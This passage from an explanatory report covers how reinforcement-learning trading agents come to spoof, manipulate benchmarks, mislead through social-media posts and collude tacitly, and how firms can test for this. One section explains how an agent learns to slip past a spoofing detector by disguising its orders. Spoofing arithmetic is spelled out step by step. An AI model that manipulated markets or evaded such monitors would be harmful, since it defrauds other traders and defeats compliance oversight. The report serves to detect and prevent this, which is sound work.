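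A firm can look for this weakness by replaying past trading days with each input shifted by its smallest normal amount or delayed by one step, and counting how often a buy order turns into a sell order. It can then add the worst cases to the training data. Hall considers extensive training of this kind, including in a closed test environment, the main way to make a model less erratic, but does not expect it to remove the problem. No firm can test every combination of small changes across hundreds of inputs, so passing the test makes a sudden reversal less likely but does not rule it out.

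## Testing a single agent for learned market manipulation

A firm's agent can learn to mislead other traders by placing orders it intends to cancel, a tactic outsiders can also use against the agent. Market manipulation means profiting by distorting a price or other traders' perception of supply and demand. An agent may learn to do this without the firm intending it, because a reward based on profit counts money earned by deception the same as any other profit.

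### Types of manipulation

A spoofer who wants to sell shares at a better price posts large buy orders just below the best bid, waits for other traders to raise their prices, sells to them and cancels the buy orders. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. Who holds that intent when an agent found the pattern by itself is a legal question, and a test can examine only the orders and their effects.

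In a pump-and-dump scheme, a trader raises the price of something it owns, either by buying more or by spreading false good news, and then sells.

Benchmark manipulation targets a reference price that other contracts depend on, such as a share's average price in the last ten minutes of the day. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays €10,000 for every cent the benchmark rises. If the trader loses €2,000 by overpaying for shares in those ten minutes but raises the benchmark by one cent, the trader ends up €8,000 ahead.

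### Why a profit-seeking agent can find spoofing

Suppose an agent has 1,000 shares to sell. It posts fake buy orders for 5,000 shares, the price rises by €0.04, and the sale brings in an extra €40. But someone might trade against the fake orders before the agent cancels them, leaving it with 5,000 unwanted shares. If it lost €0.05 on each, that would cost €250. If the chance of this is 2%, the expected cost is €5 and spoofing earns €35 on average. Spoofing is profitable on average until the chance reaches 16%, because 16% of €250 is €40.

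Q-learning can find this sequence through its ordinary update rule. The designers might allow the agent to post large buy orders because waiting in the queue is a cheap way to buy. During exploration, the agent happens to post them while it still holds 1,000 shares, then sells the shares for €40 more than usual. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for selling while large buy orders are standing rises by €4. The next time the agent posts the buy orders, it reaches a state whose best entry is €4 higher, so the entry for posting them rises by about €0.40, even though posting itself brings no reward. Repetition moves both entries towards €40. An occasional loss of €250 lowers the entry for leaving the orders in place after the sale, so the agent learns to cancel them.

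An agent can learn to spoof for profit only if the training market contains traders who react to the order book. A firm that tests an agent only on replayed prices will not find out whether it spoofs for profit, because those prices do not react to the agent's orders.

### Experiments that supplied the manipulation

Some well-known experiments show when manipulation is the best strategy, but not whether an agent would find it. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a trader in a rising market who wants to build up target holdings of two contracts. The market was a grid of eight states, where a missing seller could block the way to the target. The trader could buy and sell normally, or choose ready-made "manipulative" versions of these actions that moved the obstacle. Most moves had a reward of -1, and reaching the target had a reward of 1. The best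 policy was calculated directly from the rules of the grid, so no agent had to explore.

Spoofing was among the best actions in most states. From one state, it reached the target in two steps, while honest actions took four. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, as a fine would, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since spoofing stayed optimal in some states even when it succeeded only 10% of the time. The results were similar for pinging, in which a fast trader sends orders inside the spread and cancels them almost immediately to detect hidden orders. In a separate simulation on share-index prices over 92-day rising markets, spoofing returned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85% and simply holding 5.83%. The gap between spoofing and honest trading is small compared with their standard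 deviation of about six percentage points.

*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) also models an investor who places fake buy orders while selling. The investor weighs the extra revenue from spoofing against an expected fine, and spoofs less as the fine increases. Both models help a firm or regulator set a penalty.

A more recent study instead designed the reward to produce the behaviour. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, using a deep Q-network and a method that adjusts action probabilities directly. One kind, which they called a "manipulator", had a short time horizon and received a bonus for every change of position. This reward led it to trade often. Its trades did not affect prices, and the environment contained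 no other traders to deceive.

The manipulators had the fewest periods of heavy losses, but theirs lasted the longest. Aldridge and colleagues therefore suggest that surveillance should prioritize abnormal turnover if further tests confirm the pattern. However, they trained each configuration only once and compared the results by eye. The experiment describes how a turnover bonus affects a strategy's own returns, and is not evidence that learning agents discover manipulation.

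### Spoofing assembled from ordinary orders

In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), the agent had to find the spoofing sequence itself. The simulated market had 500 traders who bid at random around private valuations, 500 who compared the market price with their own valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Only the fast traders could fall for fake orders. The agent used table-based Q-learning. Its state consisted of seven yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it held shares, so there were at most 128 possible states. It could buy immediately, post a buy order slightly below the current price, refresh that order, cancel it, sell everything or do nothing. The reward was realised profit in dollars minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

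Byrd first trained a restricted version that could only buy or sell immediately, or do nothing, and it earned an average of $405 a day. The unrestricted version earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its waiting orders, and took its profit mainly from the traders who used the order book. A neural network that Byrd had trained to identify spoofing gave the unrestricted version's behaviour an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent also had rare but very large losses. Byrd suggests that these came from fake orders that accidentally traded, which fits the arithmetic of the 5,000-share example.

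This is good evidence that an agent can learn to spoof without being rewarded for spoofing. But Byrd had already run a hand-written spoofing strategy in the same market to confirm that it worked, and the list of actions included everything the strategy needed. The agent only had to put six actions in a profitable sequence. A deep learning agent with thousands of possible orders would have to search far more possibilities, though it would also have more ways to mislead.

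In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out the best strategy for a market maker and examined when it includes spoofing. They did not train a particular agent, so their result applies to any learning method that finds the optimum. The market maker can post a small or a large order on either side, trade at once or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus a penalty proportional to the square of its holding.

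The mechanism depends on the balance of the order book. If buyers want 800 shares at the best bid and sellers offer 200 at the best asking price, the imbalance is (800 − 200) / (800 + 200) = 0.6. Cartea and colleagues call a book buy-heavy when this number is above one third and sell-heavy when it is below minus one third. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, a sell order for Intel shares at the best price had a 2.2% chance of trading within one second when the book was balanced and a 5.6% chance when it was buy-heavy.

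Suppose a market maker has two seconds to sell one unit in a balanced market. Posting an honest sell order in both seconds gives a 4.4% chance of success. Spoofing, by posting a large buy order in the first second to tilt the book and the sell order in the next, raises the chance to 5.6%. But there is about a 2.1% chance that the large buy order trades and leaves the market maker with another unwanted unit. Whether spoofing is worthwhile therefore depends on how heavily the reward penalises holdings. For every share they examined, Cartea and colleagues found a range of penalties at which the best strategy spoofs. Market makers who tolerate more risk spoof more often, and spoofing becomes less attractive as the spread narrows. They also found that two market makers who learn side by side can coordinate their spoofing.

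The market maker in this model sometimes gains when its large order trades. It buys at the bid and can resell quickly because its own order has attracted buyers. A detector that looks only for cancelled orders would miss these cases.

The model has no "spoof" action, but it automatically cancels every large order after one step, so half of the spoofing pattern is built in. It also classifies any large order followed by an order on the opposite side as spoofing, though an honest market maker that changes its mind could produce the same sequence. Agents may also fail to learn the strategy that is best in theory. Wong and Campajola's agents fell far short of a known optimum even with a correct reward, so an agent that doesn't spoof might simply be poorly trained.

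### Moving the price by trading

The agent that learned to buy slowly and sell everything at once could not place fake orders, and it needed little information. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that started from the correct formula for market impact and estimated only its parameters. At the middle level of volatility, the agent made a small average profit after 500 training episodes, while the conventional method lost money after learning from 500 simulated orders. With 5,000 orders, the conventional method made a profit, but a smaller one than the agent's. At the lowest volatility, the conventional method with 5,000 orders did better than the agent. A firm should not assume that an agent needs to be given a model of the market to learn this kind of manipulation.

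In some markets, an agent can't profit just by pushing the price up and then selling. Many cryptocurrency exchanges replace the order book with an automated market maker, a pool of two assets that sets its price by a formula. The common constant-product formula keeps the product of the two quantities fixed. If a pool holds 100 tokens and €10,000, the price is €100. A trader who adds €1,000 receives about 9.09 tokens and raises the price to €121. Selling those tokens back, all at once or in ten pieces, returns exactly €1,000 before fees. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves for a model of such a market that a trader's own impact cancels out over a round trip. Buying to inflate the price therefore earns nothing by itself, although buying just ahead of trend-followers can still be profitable. A firm should test its agent with the impact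 rule of the market it will trade in, since a clean result in one kind of market may mean only that this manipulation was unprofitable there.

A trading agent can have an incentive to manipulate a market when it has other holdings whose value depends on that market. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Shearer and colleagues showed in 2022 that an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. It was not explicitly rewarded for manipulation, but it also held a portfolio tied to the benchmark and could gain more on that portfolio than it lost on its trades. A trading firm could create the same incentive by rewarding an agent for the value of the firm's whole portfolio. The firm can remove much of this incentive by calculating the reward from the agent's own trades and keeping the firm's other positions out of the agent's state.

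### Manipulation through social media posts

An agent can also mislead other traders through social media posts. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, connected a deep reinforcement learning agent to a language model. The simulator replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a sentiment on a scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The language model turned the sentiment into a social media post. About once a minute, a simple rule-based trader classified recent posts as positive or negative and traded accordingly. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

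The agent made an average of $533 a day across the nine securities without the posts and $803 with them. Its profit was higher with the posts for seven of the nine. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader by adjusting the sentiment of its posts.

The 50% increase in profit is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Byrd measured profits on the same hour of data that the agent had trained on, and daily results varied by thousands of dollars. If the 180 trials in each condition were independent, the $270 difference would have a standard error of about $200, so chance could explain it, though a day-by-day comparison might be more precise. The other trader's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, so the extra profit did not come mainly from that trader. It could have come from the replayed orders, if the misled trader moved prices in the agent's favor, but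 the published averages are not enough to confirm this. Byrd could have tested whether the sentiment of the posts mattered by comparing the agent's profits with those of a version that posted at random.

Even so, a detector that monitors only orders would miss this manipulation, so a firm has to record everything its agent can send to the outside world.

### Which patterns to look for

Before testing the agent, the firm should check that manipulation is profitable in its simulated market. Byrd ran 1,160 simulated days and found that a hand-written spoofer made money while the traders who used the order book lost money. Without this check, an agent may appear honest only because no trader in the simulator could be fooled.

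The firm can then search the agent's records for sequences of orders that suggest manipulation. A single order provides little evidence, because a buy order that the agent later cancels looks the same at first as one it leaves in place.

| Behaviour | Pattern in the records | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing to help a trade | Large orders on one side, a smaller trade on the other, then quick cancellation | The market moved and the orders were out of date |
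| Spoofing where a trade is welcome | A large order trades and an order on the opposite side follows at once | Ordinary market making |
| Pump-and-dump | Many small purchases, then one large sale | The agent's price forecast reversed |
| Benchmark manipulation | Loss-making trades during the benchmark period that help an outside holding | A client asked to trade at the benchmark price |
| Misleading posts | Optimistic posts shortly before sales | New information arrived between post and sale |

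A neural network can do this search at scale. Byrd's recogniser classified sequences of twenty actions, using only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. In a test set of about 520,000 sequences, it wrongly flagged 36 honest ones and missed one spoofing sequence. But the same hand-written strategy produced the spoofing examples in both the training and test data. Real markets are also messier than this test, and many honest traders cancel most of their orders.

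Flagging every order that could mislead someone would also be a mistake, because it would give a compliance team too many false alarms. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) estimated that 31% of the large orders in a sample from December 2024 could have spoofed the market, but most of them may have been genuine. The firm therefore needs evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on misleading others.

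### Comparing behaviour with and without the chance to mislead

A simulator can provide evidence of learned manipulation. The firm switches off the agent's learning and runs the same market twice with the same random events. In the first run, the other traders see the full order book. In the second, the simulator hides the agent's waiting orders from them but still lets those orders trade. If the agent earns €900 a day when its orders are visible and €150 when they are hidden, most of its profit comes from how other traders react to its waiting orders.

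An honest trader usually earns less when others can see its orders. In Cartea and colleagues' data, an Intel sell order had a 1.6% chance of trading within a second when the book was sell-heavy, against 2.2% when it was balanced. A large, genuine sell order makes the book more sell-heavy and is then harder to fill, so an honest seller would rather hide it. An agent that earns much more when others can see its orders therefore deserves a close look, even if no detector has flagged it.

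Other kinds of manipulation need a different version of the comparison. To test for benchmark manipulation, the firm can set the agent's outside holding to zero and then reverse its sign. If the agent stops buying during the benchmark period when the holding is zero and starts selling when the sign is reversed, it is trading to influence the benchmark. To test for manipulation through posts, the firm can keep the agent's trades and shuffle its posts among different times of day. Pump-and-dump trading works through completed trades, which the simulator cannot hide, so the firm can instead value the agent's sales at the prices from a run without its purchases and see how much profit is left.

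Firms can also retrain the agent without the suspect actions, as Byrd did with the restricted version. This measures how much a learner gains from being able to post and cancel orders, but it overstates how much of that gain comes from manipulation. An agent that cannot post waiting orders also loses the honest profit that market makers earn from the spread, and one that cannot cancel them has to leave outdated prices in the market. Retraining also changes the network in ways unrelated to the restriction, so firms should compare several runs of each version. Hiding the orders of a single frozen agent avoids both problems.

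The firm should also add up other traders' gains and losses. In Byrd's experiment, when the waiting orders were largest, the unrestricted agent made about $62,000 a day, while the ten traders who used the order book together lost about $7.0 million. Nearly all of that money went to the other thousand traders, who happened to benefit from the distorted prices. A firm that looked only at its agent's profit would have underestimated the harm more than a hundredfold.

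### Penalising manipulation in training

The bluntest remedy is to remove the actions an agent needs to manipulate the market. Byrd's restricted agent scored almost zero on the recogniser, but it also made very little money, and a market maker could not work under such a restriction.

Byrd therefore tried two ways of using the recogniser during training. The first reduces the reward. When the agent closes a profitable position, the training program multiplies the profit by one minus the recogniser's score for the last twenty actions, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.8 counts as $20. The second changes how likely the agent is to choose each action. The program scores the recent history with each possible action added, then multiplies that action's estimated value by one minus the score before converting the values into probabilities. If two actions have values of 3 and 2, the agent has a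 73% chance of choosing the first. If that action would complete a spoofing pattern with a score of 0.9, its value falls to 0.3 and its chance to 15%.

The table gives Byrd's average daily results. The combined figures for the ten traders who used the order book are calculated from Byrd's averages for each type of trader.

| Agent | Profit | Recogniser score | Combined result of the ten traders |
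|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 | −$14,000 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$7.0 million |
| Reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$786,000 |
| Adjusted choice | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$768,000 |

Avoiding the recogniser cost the agent about $40,000 a day, or roughly two thirds of its profit. The rare, very large losses also disappeared. Byrd, who defines "spoofing" here as a high score from the recogniser, concludes that the guided agents remained profitable without learning to spoof.

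The other columns give reason to doubt that conclusion. The guided agents earned about fifty times as much as the restricted one, and the ten traders who relied on the order book lost about 55 times as much. Some of the extra profit may be honest, because the guided agents could wait for a better price and the restricted agent could not. But if the guided agents had stopped misleading anyone, it is hard to see why those ten traders would still lose more than $750,000 a day. A run with hidden orders would help settle the question.

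The penalty may be part of the problem. Multiplying a profit by one minus the score shrinks it but never turns it into a loss. At the unrestricted agent's average score of 0.755, its daily profit of $61,764 would still count as about $15,000, far more than the restricted agent's $405. The method that adjusts choices has another flaw when every estimated value is negative, as may happen in a bad market. Multiplying a value of −3 by 0.1 gives −0.3, which makes the suspicious action look better. The chance that the agent picks it over an honest action worth −2 rises from 27% to 85%. Subtracting a fixed penalty avoids both flaws.

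The size of that penalty depends on how often the recogniser catches the behaviour. In the 5,000-share example, spoofing earns €35 on average. If the recogniser flags 90% of cases, any penalty above about €39 makes spoofing unprofitable. If it flags only 5%, the penalty has to exceed €700. A large penalty also reduces the agent's earnings from honest behaviour if the recogniser makes mistakes. With a €700 penalty, wrongly flagging 1% of honest sequences would cost the agent an average of €7 per honest sequence.

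A stronger penalty on holdings can also reduce spoofing, as Cartea and colleagues' model implies, because fake orders always carry some risk of being filled. But it can discourage agents from trading at all, so the firm should test several settings and not assume that the most profitable one is free of manipulation.

### How an agent can learn to evade the detector

Once the recogniser's score affects the reward, the agent learns from it as it learns from prices. It will stop manipulating the market if that is the easiest way to a higher reward, but it may also find a form of manipulation that the recogniser misses.

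If the penalty for a flagged sequence is €100 and the recogniser flags the 5,000-share pattern 90% of the time, spoofing loses €55 on average. The agent could instead spread fake orders for 1,000 shares over several prices and mix them with small orders on the other side. If this raises the price by only €0.02, it adds €20 to the sale. The expected loss from fake orders that trade is €1, and if the recogniser flags only 5% of such sequences, the expected penalty is €5. The disguised version therefore earns €14 on average, and Q-learning would find it as it found the original. Byrd's recogniser would be easy to evade this way because it ignores the size and price of orders.

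Wang and Wellman (2020) trained a spoofing agent against a detector that they kept improving. The agent learned to disguise its orders as market making, but its spoofing became less effective, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports. This is encouraging, since orders that resemble ordinary market making should also mislead fewer people. Other strategies might still escape the detector and work, however, and a disguise that halves the profit from each deception may let the agent repeat it far more often.

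Byrd recommends using several recognisers together, which leaves fewer gaps. A firm should also keep at least one detector out of training, preferably one built by different people from different examples, and use it only to audit the finished agent. If the training recogniser's score falls sharply while the audit detector's score hardly changes, the agent has probably learned to avoid the recogniser.

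The audit detector loses its value if the firm uses it too often. A team that retrains an agent until one version passes is selecting for agents that evade the detector, even though the detector's output is never part of the reward. This is the same mistake as choosing the best of many versions on validation data. After a failed audit, the firm should find out how the agent was making its money and change the reward or the permitted actions. It should then audit the new agent with examples that nobody has used before.

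Comparing an agent's profit when its waiting orders are visible and when they are hidden is harder to evade than a pattern detector, because it measures how much of the profit depends on other traders seeing those orders, regardless of their pattern. If an agent has a low detector score but loses most of its profit when its waiting orders are hidden, it has probably found a form of spoofing that the detector does not cover.

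## Testing whether several agents coordinate without communicating

An agent that never misleads anyone may still learn to compete less aggressively with its rivals. Economists call this tacit collusion when the rivals all profit from it without any agreement or communication. A test for spoofing will not detect it, because an agent that holds back just sends smaller orders or less generous prices. A firm has to test several agents together to look for it.

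### Why restraint can pay

Two traders meet in the same market every day. If both hold back, each earns 10 a day. If one trades aggressively instead, that trader earns 14 that day, mostly at the other's expense. From then on, both trade aggressively and each earns 7 a day.

If they met only once, breaking ranks would pay. In a repeated game, it gains 4 today and costs 3 on every later day, so the choice depends on the discount factor γ. Holding back for ever is worth 10/(1 − γ), and breaking ranks is worth 14 + 7γ/(1 − γ). Restraint is at least as good if

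10/(1 − γ) ≥ 14 + 7γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 10 ≥ 14 − 7γ, so γ must be at least 4/7 (about 0.57). Designers often set γ much higher. The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. Two days are enough if γ is at least 0.76, but one day is never enough, because it costs at most 3.

This calculation assumes that each trader knows when the other has stopped holding back. In an anonymous market, they see only the price, which also moves for unrelated reasons. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how restraint can still last, through a method now called a price-trigger strategy. Each trader holds back until the price suggests that someone has stopped doing so, then trades aggressively as punishment.

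The strategy fails if the price is too noisy. With a discount factor of 0.95 and permanent punishment, suppose the price crosses the trigger on 1% of days when both traders hold back and on 90% of days when one deviates. Deviating then gains 4 and costs about 43 in expected later profit. If those probabilities are 40% and 45%, deviating still gains 4 but costs only 0.33, because punishment is likely whatever the trader does.

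People find it hard to sustain coordination without communicating. Yan Ji, an economist who has studied the question in simulations, explained in HKUST Business School Magazine that informed investors are always tempted to deviate for a quick profit and cannot easily monitor one another.

### A market with two informed agents

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether Q-learning agents would learn such restraint by themselves. In the simulated market, a new short-lived contract, much like an option about to expire, trades in every period. The two learning agents know exactly what the contract will pay, but not how much the noise traders, who buy and sell at random, will order.

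A third group, the "information-insensitive" investors, ignores news and buys more as the price falls below the contract's average value. Pension funds that buy contracts as a hedge might behave like this. A market maker sees the combined orders of the agents and the noise traders, but not who placed each order. It sets a price that keeps its holding small and stays close to its best estimate of the contract's value.

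In a made-up example of what the agents can gain, a contract will pay €12 more than average, and each one they buy raises the price by €0.10.

| Behaviour | Each agent buys | Price rises by | Each agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40 | €8.00 | €160 |
| Both hold back as a cartel would | 30 | €6.00 | €180 |
| One breaks ranks | 45 and 30 | €7.50 | €202.50 and €135 |

In the competitive benchmark, each agent sends the order that earns it the most in that period, given the other's order. In the cartel benchmark, the two orders maximise the agents' joint profit. Dou and colleagues scored profits on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (cartel), so an agent that earned €175 here would score 0.75.

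Each agent kept a table estimating the value of every order size in every state. The state was the last period's price and the values of the last and current contracts. With 31 price levels, ten contract values and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. The discount factor was 0.95 and the learning rate 0.01. Exploration faded so slowly that an agent tried each order at random about 1.3 million times. Dou and colleagues ran every configuration 1,000 times and stopped each run only when the agents' policies had not changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. The agents exchanged no messages and never saw each other's orders.

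When noise trading was low, the agents scored about 0.75 on average, which meant profits roughly 10% above the competitive level. As Dou and colleagues increased the noise, the score fell and then rose again. Goldstein wrote in a later summary that the agents colluded at low and high noise but not in between. The 2025 paper supports a weaker claim, since the average score at intermediate noise levels was lower but still above zero.

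### How agents learn to punish

At low noise, the agents had learned a price-trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues explain in three steps how an agent can learn such a strategy by updating a table of numbers.

Early in training, both agents act mostly at random, and aggressive orders do best against a random rival. As they explore less, both agents therefore trade aggressively and move the price a long way. Their profits are low, so they lower their value estimates for states that follow an extreme price.

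An aggressive order after a modest price leads to one of those poor states, and the Q-learning update passes that state's low value back to the entry for the order. With the payoffs of the opening example, earning 7 for ever is worth 140, so that entry falls towards 14 + 0.95 × 140 = 147. The entry for a cautious order has hardly changed, because the agent rarely uses it. If that entry is still 150 from early training, the agent switches to cautious orders.

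Once both agents have switched, trading cautiously earns 10 every period and its entry climbs towards 200. But the aggressive order still has the highest entry after an extreme price, so the agents end up trading cautiously until the price jumps and aggressively afterwards, though neither has a representation of a rival or a punishment.

This strategy works only if the price reveals something about the agents' orders. Dou and colleagues prove that it requires many information-insensitive investors as well as low noise. Without these investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the contract's value from the orders. Informed traders must then trade so cautiously to protect their information that noise dominates the price.

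### How bad luck removes aggressive orders

At high noise the agents traded cautiously for a different reason. For example, ignoring later rewards, an aggressive order might have a true average reward of 12 and a cautious one 10. The agent's estimates are correct at first, but the noise traders happen to buy heavily at the same moment and the aggressive order loses 40. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate falls from 12 to 12 + 0.1 × (−40 − 12) = 6.8. The agent now prefers the cautious order, and if it has stopped exploring, it never corrects its estimate of the aggressive one.

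Good luck has no such lasting effect. A reward of 64 would raise the estimate to 17.2, but the agent would then keep sending aggressive orders, and their ordinary results would bring the estimate back towards 12. Bad luck therefore makes the agent permanently abandon orders, most often aggressive ones because their results vary more. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. They label it "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence".

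A smaller learning rate protects against it. At a rate of 0.01, the same loss would lower the estimate only to 11.48, still above 10. In the high-noise simulations, agents with the lowest learning rate scored only 0.1 to 0.2, while most agents with high rates scored 0.8 or more.

### How the experiment separates the two causes

High profits alone do not show which mechanism produced them, so Dou and colleagues disturbed the market after training. They added an unexpected burst of noise orders worth about 0.25%, 2.5%, 11.5% or 15% of an agent's usual order. In markets with little noise trading, the agents did not react to the smallest burst. After each of the three larger bursts, they traded more aggressively in the next period and more weakly in the period after that. The initial increase was similar for all three. A price trigger would produce this pattern, in which the reaction starts at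 a threshold and then barely grows with the size of the burst.

They also forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period, which raised its profit and lowered its rival's. At low noise, both agents traded aggressively in the next period and both lost profit. At high noise, the rival did not react and the first agent returned to its old order.

| Change | If agents use a price trigger | If agents have discarded aggressive orders |
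|---|---|---|
| One agent breaks ranks for a period | Both trade aggressively next | The rival does not react |
| More noise trading | Extra profit falls | Extra profit rises |
| Higher discount factor | Extra profit rises | Little change |
| Higher learning rate | Effect depends on the amount of exploration | Extra profit rises |

In another test at low noise, they retrained the agents without the last price in their state, and the score dropped to zero. This is strong evidence that the agents need the price to sustain their restraint. It is not quite conclusive, because removing the price also made the table 31 times smaller and so easier to learn. Replacing the real last price with a random one would have kept the table the same size.

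### Who loses when agents hold back

In the made-up contract, competition moves the price €8 towards a true change of €12, while the cartel moves it only €6, so the remaining gap grows from €4 to €6. Dou and colleagues measure the information in prices by comparing the variance of informed orders with that of noise orders. The cartel's orders are three quarters as large and have only 56% of the variance, so prices lose almost half their information by this measure. Dou and colleagues also found that liquidity fell, meaning that random orders left the market maker with a larger imbalance to absorb.

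At low noise, each agent earned about 54 per period and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108, while the noise traders and the market maker roughly broke even. Collusion raised the agents' profits by only about 10%, so each would still have earned around 49 by competing. At high noise, the agents again earned about 54 each, but 88 of their combined profit came from the information-insensitive investors and 20 from the noise traders.

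Dou and colleagues increased the number of agents from two to nine. This helped only at low noise, where the score fell once there were four or more agents. At high noise, they report that the score rose, although their own theory predicts a fall.

### Agents that plan ahead

The agents in that study react to the current state. The same three economists have since studied agents with a planning module, which predicts how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators, arbitrageurs who have too little capital to correct every price, and "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because the price has risen.

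When good news arrives, the speculators buy together and push the price above the contract's true value. The feedback investors then buy too, and the speculators sell to them, causing what Goldstein (2026) describes as a crash-like reversal. The pattern also occurs in reverse, with the price falling too far. It resembles a single agent's pump-and-dump scheme, except that several agents coordinate it without exchanging messages.

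Such a scheme should be harder to sustain than simple restraint. If the true value is €100 and the price has reached €110, every speculator would like to sell before the others do, so a plan that suited everyone at €100 no longer suits anyone, a problem Dou calls time inconsistency. Punishment is also weak, because if someone spoils the plan early and no bubble forms, the others have little profit to withhold. When feedback trading was strong, the simulated agents nevertheless found a workable scheme, based on what Dou calls compounded price triggers.

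Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents this as something AI speculators "could" do. That caution is appropriate, because the result depends on investors who reliably chase prices and on an ability to plan that the designers supplied. Still, the result counts against the idea that better agents will stop coordinating. Other traders lose a little in every period when agents trade with restraint, but they can lose a lot at once in a bubble.

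### Two agents selling the same share

Most of this evidence comes from table-based Q-learning. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026, first circulated in 2024) used neural networks and a task closer to what brokers do. Two agents each had to sell 100 shares, priced at $10, in ten steps. They trained with double deep Q-learning, in which one network picks the action and a second estimates its value, so that a lucky overestimate is less likely to reinforce itself. Each agent's state was the time, its own remaining shares and the last price.

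Every share sold lowers the price for both agents, so each would like to sell before the other. In the competitive solution, each sells about 19 shares in the first step and only four in the last. If they cooperated, each would sell ten shares per step and avoid the extra cost of large early orders. Lillo and Macrì's impact formula implies these approximate costs, ignoring who goes first within a step:

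| Behaviour | Cost to each seller |
|---|---|
| Both compete | $11.22 |
| Both sell evenly | $11.00 |
| One sells early, the other evenly | $9.70 and $13.40 |

Cooperation saves each agent only 22 cents on a $1,000 sale, while an agent that defects as the others cooperate saves about $1.30, so the incentive to defect is comparatively large.

Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs of agents at each of three noise levels, for 5,000 sales per pair, and tested each pair on another 2,500. With almost no noise, most pairs' average costs fell between the competitive and cooperative levels. At the two higher noise levels, about half did. In most of the other pairs, one agent sold quickly and paid less while the slower one paid more. Averaged across all pairs, the agents sold at a nearly even rate, but that average often combines a fast seller and a slow one. Agents trained at low noise and tested at high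 noise, or the reverse, behaved much as before.

The design favoured this outcome in one respect, because when the agents explored, they chose amounts centred on selling the remaining shares evenly, which is the cooperative schedule. Lillo and Macrì checked this by centring exploration on the competitive schedule instead, and the agents still drifted towards even selling. They also trained one agent against a rival that always followed the competitive schedule, and the agent learned to follow it too, which shows that the networks could learn to compete.

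Even so, Lillo and Macrì decline to call the result tacit collusion. They follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who reserves the term for strategies that reward restraint and punish departures from it, and they left the test for punishment to future work. They seem unlikely to find much, because the price returned to $10 at the start of every sale and an agent's state held nothing from earlier sales. An agent could therefore respond to a fast seller only within the ten steps of the same sale.

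### Market makers that do not undercut

Market makers can collude by quoting a wide spread. Normally, a market maker who offers a slightly better price than a rival takes the rival's trades. The economist Hao Yang reports in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, conference slides about Dou and colleagues' paper, that Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo found that Q-learning market makers fail to undercut one another. These market makers faced adverse selection, so every quote was risky.

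In Yang's simulations, Q-learning speculators attack a currency less often than theory predicts. Yang sees this as the same dislike of risky actions found in the over-pruning result. In this setting, the excessive caution prevents crises, so the flaw does not always harm others.

Lillo and Macrì cite two further studies of market makers. Rama Cont and Wei Xiong trained several market-making agents with deep reinforcement learning and found that they settled on spreads above the competitive level. Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and José Penalva found that collusion depends on the tick size, the smallest price step the exchange allows.

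The tick size can determine whether undercutting raises a market maker's profit. Suppose two market makers split 1,000 trades equally and earn two cents on each, so each makes €10. If the tick is one cent, a market maker that undercuts the other wins all the trades but earns only one cent on each, so it still makes €10. If the tick is a tenth of a cent, it makes €19 by undercutting. An agent that learns not to undercut in the first market may therefore have learned only that undercutting gains nothing. A firm should work out the competitive outcome for the actual tick before it treats a wide spread as a warning sign.

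### Is this really collusion?

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". Brown argues that the word means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, yet Dou and colleagues state in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. Brown counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in 44 pages.

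Under Dou and colleagues' behavioural definition, agents collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. This definition covers the over-pruning agents, which never punish another agent. Harrington's narrower definition would exclude them but include the agents with a price trigger. Brown's complaint is therefore fair for over-pruning, where "collusion" suggests a joint strategy that does not exist.

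The claim that the agents did nothing unusual is less convincing. Dou and colleagues measured only the restraint beyond the competitive benchmark, which already includes the caution informed traders use in ordinary markets to avoid giving away what they know. At low noise, this extra restraint vanished when the agents could not see the last price, which would be odd if it were just sensible trading.

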